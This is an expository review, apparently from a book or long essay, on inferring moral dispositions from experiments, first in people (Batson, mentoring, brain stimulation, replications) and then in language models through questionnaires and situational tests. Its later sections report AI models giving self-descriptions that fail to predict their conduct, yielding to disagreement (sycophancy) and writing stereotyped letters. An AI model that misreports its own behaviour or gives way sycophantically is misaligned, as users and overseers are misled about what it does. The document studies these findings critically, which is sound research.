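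The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the philosophical part of the objection by distinguishing being the same person (numerical identity) from having similar qualities. A thirty-year-old who saves for her own retirement is acting for herself because she and the seventy-year-old who will spend the money are the same person. A student and her sister are two people, however similar they are. Choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that the student thinks she is her sister, and she would be deluded if she did. So even if Cialdini's group is right that oneness causes helping, it doesn't follow that the help is selfish, because oneness could make people care about somebody else.

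Cialdini and colleagues' methodological objection is stronger. Batson ruled out fear of disapproval in one situation, sadness in another and the wish for shared joy in a third, but they argue that different egoistic motives may cause helping in different situations. Even if sadness does not explain helping in one experiment, it may do so in another that did not control for it. Only an experiment that excluded all the egoistic motives at once could test egoism as a whole, and their own experiment controlled for only a few.

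### Inferring motives from patterns of choice

Batson's method can be used for other dispositions too. In In-Mind's *Altruism*, members of his group describe it as changing whether helping is the most effective way to reach one goal or another. The researcher has to do four things:

1. List the motives that could produce the act.
2. Find a feature of the situation that makes the act useful for one motive but not for another, such as whether a person can leave or whether anyone will know.
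3. Vary that feature at random and keep everything else the same.
4. Compare the pattern of choices with what each motive predicts.

A disposition concerns what someone would do in various conditions, including ones that have not occurred, so a single act is weak evidence of it. A woman who returns a wallet might do so because she is honest or because somebody saw her pick it up. If people like her return wallets equally often on busy and empty streets, the second explanation becomes much less plausible. A thousand returns on a busy street would not help distinguish the two explanations, because either motive would lead people to return wallets there.

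The pattern can only distinguish between motives that someone has thought of, though, as the example of divine punishment shows. It also comes from comparing groups. Each of Batson's participants saw Elaine under one set of conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how any one woman would have acted under the others. To find that out, a researcher would have to test the same woman repeatedly, and she would probably guess the purpose of the experiment after seeing a second stranger suffer.

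### A mentor for a year

In Batson's experiments, the change to the situation lasted less than an hour. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, tested whether a much longer change can make children more prosocial, which here means more inclined to trust and benefit others. Fabian Kosse told Gysi, in *Exposure to a prosocial role model shows strong effects*, that the team had written several mainly descriptive papers before realising they needed causal evidence.

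The researchers used a German mentoring programme called "Balu und Du" (Baloo and You). They randomly chose 212 of 590 primary-school children from disadvantaged families to be offered a mentor and used the other 378 as a control group. The mentors, mostly university students, spent about one afternoon a week with the child for up to a year. The researchers measured prosociality by combining how much children gave away in sharing games, how much they said they trusted people, and how their mothers rated their everyday behaviour.

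The offer of a mentor raised this combined measure by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference persisted two years after the programme. If scores are normally distributed, about 60 percent of the children offered a mentor scored above the control group's average. The increase closed most or all of the gap with children from better-off homes. Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which may have influenced their ratings but is very unlikely to have influenced how much the children gave away.

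Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than a correlation between family background and kindness. It shows that having a mentor makes children act and describe themselves more prosocially on average, but not that the three measures have a common cause. A mentor takes a child to new places, listens to him, sets an example and perhaps gives his mother a free afternoon. Some children may have become more generous, while others may have learned that unfamiliar adults can be trusted.

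### Brain stimulation and honesty

In 2017, Michel Maréchal, Alain Cohn, Giuseppe Ugazio and Christian Ruff reported an intervention much closer to the moment of decision. They passed a weak current through electrodes on the scalp (transcranial direct current stimulation) to make the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more excitable. This region at the front of the brain is active when people control impulses and weigh competing goals. The 145 participants played a die-rolling game for money, much like those used to test the Honesty-Humility scale.

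Participants who received sham stimulation, in which they wore the electrodes but received no lasting current, lied on about 37 percent of the rolls where lying would have earned them money. Those who received stimulation that increased excitability lied on about 15 percent. The stimulation did not measurably change their moral beliefs, their impulsivity, their mood or how much they wanted the money. In a second experiment with 156 people, it did not reduce lies that benefited someone else. Maréchal and his co-authors concluded that the stimulation affects how people resolve a conflict between honesty and their own gain.

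This result is impressive, but other studies have not consistently found such effects. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes earlier research on how stimulating the prefrontal cortex affects deception as sparse and contradictory, with negligible effects. *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, which had about 30 people in each group, reports less deception in only one of two conditions. However, the share of participants who deceived fell from 94 to 74 percent in that condition and from 94 to 77 percent in the other, so the contrast between the conditions is less clear than the reported finding suggests.

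### What else the experimenter changed

The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that experiments like these rarely identify a psychological cause. On the interventionist account of causation, to show that empathy causes helping, an experimenter must change empathy without affecting helping by another route. Eronen thinks psychological interventions are typically "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. Researchers also can't easily check which variables they changed, because they can't measure mental states directly.

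A participant who read in Elaine's questionnaire that Elaine shared her values may have felt more empathy, but may also have liked Elaine more, believed her story more readily, or hoped to become her friend. Cialdini's objection is one version of this problem.

Researchers can partly answer Eronen by raising empathy in different ways. Batson raised empathy for Elaine by making her seem similar to the participants, and for Janet by instructing participants to imagine her feelings. If both methods increase helping, a side effect of only one method cannot be the whole explanation, but a side effect of both still could be. Cialdini and colleagues cite a study in which people told to take another person's perspective then saw more of themselves in that person, so this instruction may produce oneness as well as empathy.

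In 1990, Dovidio and others had participants imagine how a young woman felt about one of two quite different problems. This made people more likely to help her with that problem, whereas a general good mood or liking for her should have increased help with either one. The result rules out several rival explanations, though it doesn't isolate empathy perfectly.

The mentoring trial shows that mentoring has effects, whatever states it works through, and a school deciding whether to pay for mentors may need to know only that. Eronen's argument applies to the further claim that one particular state, such as empathy or a concern for honesty, produced those effects.

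### Average effects and single acts

Even a clean average effect may not explain what a particular person did. Batson's experiment and the brain-stimulation study show that how much it explains depends on the numbers.

When escape was easy, 18 percent of participants helped Elaine if she was different from them and 91 percent helped if she was similar. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 73 percent (91 − 18) of such people would therefore help only a similar Elaine. So we can infer from the group averages that similarity made the difference for at least 80 percent (73/91) of the individuals who helped a similar Elaine when escape was easy.

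The effect of brain stimulation was smaller, and the same calculation gives a much less definite answer. When a lie would have paid, 63 percent of reports were honest without real stimulation and 85 percent with it. Stimulation must have turned at least 22 percent of the reports from lies to honest reports, and at most 37 percent, the share that were lies without it. So it accounts for between 26 percent (22/85) and 44 percent (37/85) of the honest reports in the stimulated group. Most of those reports would have been honest anyway, and we can't tell which ones.

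The average gain in the mentoring trial could likewise mean that every child improved by a quarter of a standard deviation, or that one child in four improved by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not change.

### Manipulations that fail to replicate

Some manipulations meant to change moral conduct seem to have no effect when other researchers try them. In a well-known 2008 experiment, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less than people who had recalled books they had read. Verschuere et al. (2018) repeated the experiment in laboratories around the world. Their main analysis combined 19 replications and 4,674 people. Among participants who had a chance to cheat, those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than those who had recalled books. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31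 more, so there was no sign that the reminder reduced cheating.

A more recent case concerns regulatory fit, the sense of rightness people have when they pursue a goal in a way that suits them. Someone who is mainly motivated by possible gains, for instance, experiences fit when she goes about a task eagerly. In 2022, Achar and Lee reported that fit intensifies people's moral tendencies, so that honest people become more honest and dishonest people more dishonest. In statistical terms, this is an interaction:

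conduct = a + b(trait) + c(fit) + d(trait × fit)

Here b is how strongly the trait predicts conduct without fit, and d is how much stronger that relation is with fit. If higher scores mean more honest conduct, Achar and Lee's claim requires d to be positive.

Ścigała, Schild and Pfattheicher (2025) tested this in *Revisiting regulatory fit and its effect on honesty*, which reports three preregistered studies with 3,150 participants in total. According to Aarhus University's *Does "feeling right" make us act right?*, they measured character with the Honesty-Humility scale and a scale of moral disengagement (how readily people excuse their own wrongdoing). The outcomes were cheating in a task with real money and what people said they would report on a tax return. Regulatory fit did not change how the character scores related to conduct. FORRT's replication database, in the entry *Regulatory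 fit intensifies moral predispositions*, lists this as the only attempt to replicate the original research and records it as failed.

A failed replication is most informative when the sample is large, especially for interactions, which are hard to estimate. If each of the three studies had 1,050 participants, half of whom experienced fit, one study could estimate the difference in the trait–conduct correlation between participants with and without fit to within about .12, and all three together could estimate it to within about .07. That would be enough to detect a strong amplifying effect, but not to rule out a very small one.

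In the replications, people's Honesty-Humility scores remained related to their conduct with or without fit, so the results do not count against the trait as a predictor. They are not evidence that it is a cause either, because the experimenters tried to change how strongly people's character showed in their conduct, not how honest they were.

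## Personality and morality questionnaires answered by language models

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then usually trained further to act as an assistant. It normally starts each new conversation with no record of earlier ones, so researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times from the same starting point. Batson could not do this with his participants, because showing someone a second suffering stranger would have made her suspicious. Many researchers have given models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, and have treated the scores as measures of a model's personality or morals.

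### How a model answers a questionnaire

The researcher sends the model instructions, an item such as "I worry about things", and numbered answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A program extracts the number from the model's reply, and the researcher averages the numbers as she would for a person.

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model has to make some choices that don't arise with people. She can ask each item in a new conversation, or ask them all in one, where the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. She also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most probable next word. At higher temperatures its replies vary, so she asks each item several times and averages the answers.

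The best-known evidence that language models' personality scores are meaningful comes from a study by Greg Serapio-García and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and reached a journal in 2025. According to the summary in Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, they gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and collected more than half a million answers. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, the trait scores correlated at about .80 to .90 with established measures of the same traits. Larger models may do better in general. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) mentions that larger versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google model from 2022, gave more reliable personality scores than smaller ones.

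*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliability and validity for only eight of the 18 models they tested. Correlations require respondents who differ, so Serapio-García and colleagues put descriptions of different people into the prompts. Jung and colleagues question this way of obtaining a sample.

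Suppose one prompt describes a shy librarian and another describes a salesman who loves parties. A model that understands the descriptions will give the librarian low scores and the salesman high scores on any extraversion questionnaire, so scores on two such questionnaires will correlate highly. This correlation shows that the model can keep to a description, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned character. Most later studies therefore assign no character and treat each model as one respondent.

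### Response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models. They wanted to know whether the models' scores differ because of the traits or because of response bias, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

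xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait, bᵢ is the response bias, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The keying kⱼ is +1 for an item that expresses the trait and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, which expresses its opposite. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is keyed +1 and "I keep my cool" is keyed −1.

On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, someone who worries a lot might answer 4 to the item about worrying and 2 to the item about keeping cool. Their trait score is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two answers, which is 4. Their bias is the average of the two answers minus the midpoint, which is 0. A model that answers 4 to both items gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only items about worrying, the person and the model would have looked equally neurotic.

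The equation also shows which of the two explains the differences among respondents. If we ignore the error term, a respondent's average answer is θ + b on the ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between these averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two, so if ρ is the correlation between the averages,

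share of variance due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the 56 models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 percent of the variance among people and 84 percent among models. Across the Big Five, it accounted for 9 to 16 percent among people and 81 to 90 percent among models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of .85 to .96. On instruments balanced between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the correlations among items were about zero. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the models' apparent consistency, compared with −.41 for people.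 The behavioural tasks were no better than the questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model biased towards answering B will appear consistently risk-seeking.

These results are a serious problem for any study that used mostly one-directional items. But the figures of 81 to 90 percent describe differences among models, so they do not mean that bias makes up most of any one model's answer. If training had made all assistants almost equally agreeable, even small biases would account for most of the variance in their agreeableness scores.

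The results also depend on which models were tested. Forty-six were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so many were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The other ten were proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues used in April and May 2026, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4. These had about half as much bias as the open models on average, and their median bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness matched that of people. However, Meyer and colleagues point out that a person's estimated bias includes random error. Averaging across people removes this error, and the proprietary models were still more biased than the average person. Ten models are also too few to show much about proprietary models in general.

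Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the bias. A trained habit of agreeing with users would push all models toward "agree", but some leaned the other way. The bias was also fairly stable within each model. A few months later, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reported that repeated questionnaires give stable profiles that distinguish models, though less well across languages than within one. Both findings can be true, because a stable preference for high numbers would help to identify a model just as a stable trait would.

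### Question order, paraphrase and reasoning

A model's answers can also change with the order of the questions, even when the trait and the scale stay the same. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested 29 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and, for one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They gave the models a Big Five questionnaire and one on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with the items in 250 different orders. They mostly used temperature 0, so the variation came from the order and not from random sampling.

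Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit a language model made no clear difference; for example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Letting a model reason in writing before it answered mostly made its answers less consistent, apparently because it produced different justifications on different runs. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but made the four larger models more consistent.

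Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour seems too strong for the largest models. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3, and few people would call it unstable. If the errors on nine such items were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1, but they may not be, since one early answer can influence many later ones. We would also need to know how much people's answers vary under the same treatment, which the study did not test.

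Jung and colleagues ran a harsher test by reversing the order of the answers in questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen 2.5, two Mistral models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In one condition, the answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead of the reverse, with each number still attached to the same words. This should hardly affect a respondent who reads the answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 percent of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent on the sexism scale, which is roughly what random answering would give.

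Rephrasing the items affected the models' answers much less. Jung and colleagues also gave the original and rephrased items to 150 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as the people. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark also left most answers unchanged. The models therefore seem to follow the meaning of an item better than the layout of the scale.

### Sexism, racism and morality tests against behaviour

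For each of the three questionnaires, Jung and colleagues chose a task that people actually give to models:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and a program counted words associated with gender stereotypes.
- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. Jung and colleagues measured whether users who said they were white got more prosperous neighbourhoods than users who said they were Black.
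- For morality, measured with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which moral values the advice supported.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = .47). But no questionnaire score had more than a weak positive correlation with the corresponding behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in letters and recommendations.

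Jung and colleagues suggest that an openly sexist statement triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible and would explain why a model can reject every prejudiced statement and still write a stereotyped letter. The negative correlations are imprecise. With 17 models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of .47 runs from about 0 to almost .8, and the behavioural comparisons used 16. The data are good evidence against a strong positive relation between prejudice scores and biased behaviour, but weak evidence that lower scores go with more bias.

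The behavioural measures are also open to dispute. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but Jung and colleagues cite a letter it wrote praising a woman's "warm and generous spirit" as an example of biased behaviour. Someone could write that phrase without believing that women are too easily offended. The letters may measure how far a model follows stereotypes in its training text, and the questionnaire how far it endorses hostile claims. If so, a weak correlation between them would be less surprising.

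### Items that reveal what they measure

Questionnaire items often name the trait they measure or use a close synonym. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether this wording explains why models answer so consistently. They used eight open models from 2024 and 2025, with smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS.

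Each model answered two questionnaires on basic values, such as benevolence and power, and two on the Big Five. Song and colleagues then took 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and these ratings showed which values and traits went with which replies. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. If the replies typical of benevolent people were more probable than those typical of people who want power, benevolence would rank above power in the model's profile.

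Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for personality. The questionnaire rankings correlated at only .11 to .31 with rankings based on the models' replies. For people, however, questionnaire scores helped to predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

Models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured, but could hardly ever tell which trait a reply reflected. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variance in the models' ratings on the original Big Five questionnaire and 24 percent on the rewritten version. For values, the drop was smaller, from 53 to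 43 percent, and could have been due to chance.

This experiment changed the questionnaire's wording, so it supports a claim that a correlation could not, that obvious wording causes part of the consistency in the Big Five answers. The experiment does not show that the rest comes from a trait, because the rewritten items still give some clues.

The comparison with replies is also weak because the models did not write the supplied replies, and a reply can be improbable because it is long or oddly phrased. Song and colleagues got the same overall result when they adjusted for length, and the models' own replies were often about as probable as the best of the supplied ones. But a study of freely written text would be closer to how people use these systems.

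### A questionnaire written for language models

In 2025, the AI researcher Pengrui Han and others compared language models' Big Five scores with their behaviour on tasks involving risk-taking, sycophancy (giving way to other people's opinions), honesty and implicit bias. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, summarises the results. The models described themselves coherently, but their descriptions failed to predict their behaviour. For risk-taking, the direction of the associations between scores and behaviour matched research on people about as often as expected by chance. The match was best for honesty, especially in larger models, and Qwen 235B, from 2025, matched best overall.

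One possible explanation is that the Big Five are the wrong concepts for language models, because they cover differences, such as how much people enjoy parties, that do not apply to models. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Contreras gave the items to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. The models, all available in early 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

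Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors, which were reliable (alphas of .93 or more) and nearly the same in both halves of the data. Contreras then sent each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the questionnaire scores, human ratings and language model ratings correlated across the 25 models.

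| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (staying within the request) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusals) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, confident opinions) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
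| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. The gap remains without borrowed human concepts, so those concepts do not fully explain it. Noisy ratings do not fully explain it either, because the raters judged guardedness most reliably, yet the models' self-reports on that factor correlated slightly negatively with the ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters placed it slightly above average.

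Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but the interval around that estimate runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. Twenty-five models are too few to rule out a moderate relation for any single factor, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50. The average across factors is much better evidence than the result for any one factor.

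The column for model judges shows that, on responsiveness, they agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than the human raters did. A researcher who used only language models to check the self-descriptions might have been misled into concluding that the questionnaire was valid. The difference between the model judges and the human raters was only just significant, in a single test, so it needs repeating.

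The questionnaire may not measure a coherent self-description. Besides statements to agree or disagree with, Contreras wrote scenarios with four possible responses. A model's ratings of statements about a behaviour did not predict its choices in scenarios about the same behaviour, and the correlation across models averaged −.07. Perhaps the rating format prompts a style of answering that models use only for surveys.

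### Intentions about a specific act

The strongest case for self-reports comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who think earlier researchers asked the wrong kind of question. Even in people, broad traits predict a specific act poorly. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour focuses instead on a particular act in a particular context. On this theory, what people do depends mainly on what they intend to do. Their intention depends on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them (the subjective norm), and how much control they believe they have. Researchers using the theory ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

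Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, released between 2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two Qwen models, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. They used four tasks:

- In a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, where each card could bring a gain or a loss.
- To test sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw somebody disagree, and answered again.
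- To test honesty, it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, then reviewed the answer and stated its confidence again.
- To test implicit bias, it did a written version of a test that asks people to pair words with social groups.

"Honesty" here means well-calibrated confidence. A model could do well on this task and still deceive somebody for gain, the behaviour that the cheating games measure.

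For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and general instructions across about 54 runs, and correlated the model's answers with its behaviour. Each correlation is therefore within one model, whereas Contreras compared different models. In half of the experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in the other half, the task was in a new conversation without the questionnaire. The last column shows how strongly a model's behaviour in one arrangement correlated with its behaviour in the other.

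| Task and questionnaire scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game (intention) | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation was .25 over all four tasks and .40 without the implicit-bias task, which is within the usual range for people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on the other three tasks, with no correlation above .07. So the choice of questions matters, and some of the earlier failures may come from asking about broad traits.

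When the questions and the behavioural tests were given in separate conversations, the models' answers still predicted their behaviour for honesty. For implicit bias, the correlation was strong but reversed: stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more bias. For sycophancy, there was no longer a correlation. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

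### Common causes and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's actions may match its questionnaire answers. In common-cause coupling, a trait that persists across conversations, such as a tendency produced by training, shapes both. In context priming, they match because the questionnaire is still in the conversation when the model acts.

A person's answer can match their later behaviour for either of two reasons. Suppose a woman says in the morning that she would return a lost wallet, and finds one that afternoon. She may return it because her upbringing made her honest, which also explains her answer, or because she doesn't want to be a hypocrite after saying she would. In the second case, she might have kept the wallet if she hadn't said that.

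On the interventionist account, if the answer and the act share a common cause, changing the answer would leave the act unchanged, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. With priming, the questionnaire itself affects the act. It may therefore predict the act very well but be useless for predicting what the model will do for a user who has never given it a questionnaire.

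The results for sycophancy fit priming. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements, with a correlation of .59, but their behaviour was not. Removing the questionnaire therefore seems to have changed how readily they gave way. The experiment does not show whether the questions or the models' own answers had this effect, because the new conversation removed both. A researcher could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answer with a different one.

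A correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour is better evidence of a common cause if it persists when the two are measured in separate conversations, but that cause may not lie in training. The paired conversations shared their temperature, seed and general instructions. If one set of instructions made a model more careful, it could increase both the concern for accuracy that the model reports and its actual accuracy.

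The scoring raises a further doubt, because it could produce a correlation between answers and behaviour even if the behaviour never changed. Each model answered two versions of a questionnaire, about opposite policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues adjusted the sign of the behavioural score to fit the policy. Suppose a model shows a bias of 0.5 in every run, agrees strongly (5) that it intends to avoid bias, and agrees weakly (2) that it intends to follow its intuition. If the adjustment changes the behavioural score to −0.5 for the first version and leaves it at 0.5 for the second, answers and behaviour will correlate at −1. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the implicit-bias result held in a check that compared the two versions directly. No clean check of this kind was possible for honesty, and they call that result provisional.

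### Human objections and new ones

The semantic objection carries over most directly to language models. Arnulf and colleagues could predict how people's answers correlate from the wording of the items alone. A language model has learned from text which statements go together, so its answers should be coherent whether or not they describe its conduct. For people, one could still reply that a person's first answer might depend on how honest she is, even if the rest followed from it. A model's first answer may instead depend on what its developer trained it to say about itself, or on which option is listed first.

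Like language models, people can describe themselves flatteringly. Professors, for example, overstated how many student emails they answered, and their claims were only weakly related to their actual replies. But the reasons probably differ. A professor may want to think well of himself or impress a researcher, while a model's developers may have directly rewarded the kind of sentence it is asked to endorse. The models' training data probably also included many of the standard questionnaires and discussions of them.

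Response bias has only a small effect on people's answers, and a balanced questionnaire mostly removes it. In many language models, the bias affects answers more than the trait being measured does, and balancing the items also removes most of the apparent reliability.

It is even harder to define a sample of models. Psychologists can draw thousands of people who grew up in different homes. The 25 or 56 models in these studies come from a limited number of developers, and versions from one developer share training data and methods, so they resemble members of a few families more than unrelated people. This makes it harder to tell even whether self-reports could help someone choose between models. Kocielnik and colleagues think they could, because differences in self-report correlated with differences in behaviour across their 11 models. Contreras found almost no such relation across 25 mostly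 newer models. The studies used different models, questions and tasks, so we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement.

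## Testing a language model's dispositions by changing its situation and its internal states

Researchers can often learn more by experimenting on a single language model than by comparing a few dozen related ones. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and every copy started from that file begins in the same state. Researchers can give one copy a request, give another the same request with one detail changed, and repeat this thousands of times. They can also retrain the model on new examples or change its internal activity while it produces an answer.

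A researcher can observe the same language model in both conditions of an experiment, which nobody can do with a person. Batson, for example, could not find out what a woman in one condition would have done in the other. The researcher may not need to sample many of the model's answers, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. That probability describes this particular model, and not just the proportion of similar respondents who would give the answer.

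### Unpleasant stories before a moral choice

Situationists point out that small, morally irrelevant things can change how people treat one another. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of four language models by putting a short story before a moral question. Shaw and colleagues used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a database of texts that people had rated for pleasantness. In a pleasant one, you wake up rested on a Saturday and read the newspaper over breakfast. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty.

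Most of the questions came from a collection of scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 of these scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring him. The models could only answer "A" or "B", and each scenario appeared with the answers in both orders, so a preference for one letter would cancel out. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that a model chose the better action in these 687 scenarios.

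| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that the stories can shift moral judgements by over 30 percent. This figure comes from Llama, and about two thirds of the drop also occurred after a neutral story. Perhaps any long, irrelevant text disrupts such a small model. Qwen3's results are better evidence of an emotional effect, because neutral stories slightly improved its choices and unpleasant ones made them much worse. GPT-4.1 made bad choices less than one percentage point more often after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones, although this more than tripled the rate, from 0.36 to 1.25 percent.

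The models also judged other people's everyday actions. Qwen3's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 12 percent without a story, 17 percent after a neutral one and 33 percent after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1 again differed, and was slightly more likely to condemn an action after a neutral story than after an unpleasant one. Shaw and colleagues also showed two models unpleasant pictures, which changed the probability of the better action by less than two percentage points.

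Shaw and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the assumption that models have stable values. This is true for Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3. But three of the four models chose the better action at least 86 percent of the time even in the worst condition, which would satisfy Doris's requirement that a trait make good conduct markedly more likely than chance. The models were either small or, by 2026, well behind the best available, so the study provides little evidence about newer ones.

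It is also unclear what the stories changed. Both the story and the question are about "you", so a model might answer as it expects the person in the story to act. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 reason in writing before answering, it wrote that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced their decision. This looks like a prediction about an annoyed person, which could lower the score even if the model would help a real user just as readily after reading the same story. Reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce it.

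### Improving one option step by step

A model could be unaffected by irrelevant stories and still have incoherent values. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and others reported that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models get larger. They found that they could represent the models' choices with a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reply in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that such a function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

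They took outcomes from Mazeika's study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Models then compared each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the options reversed half the time. For each ladder and each fixed statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, which are the shares of trials in which the model preferred that step. A coherent model should satisfy

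p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

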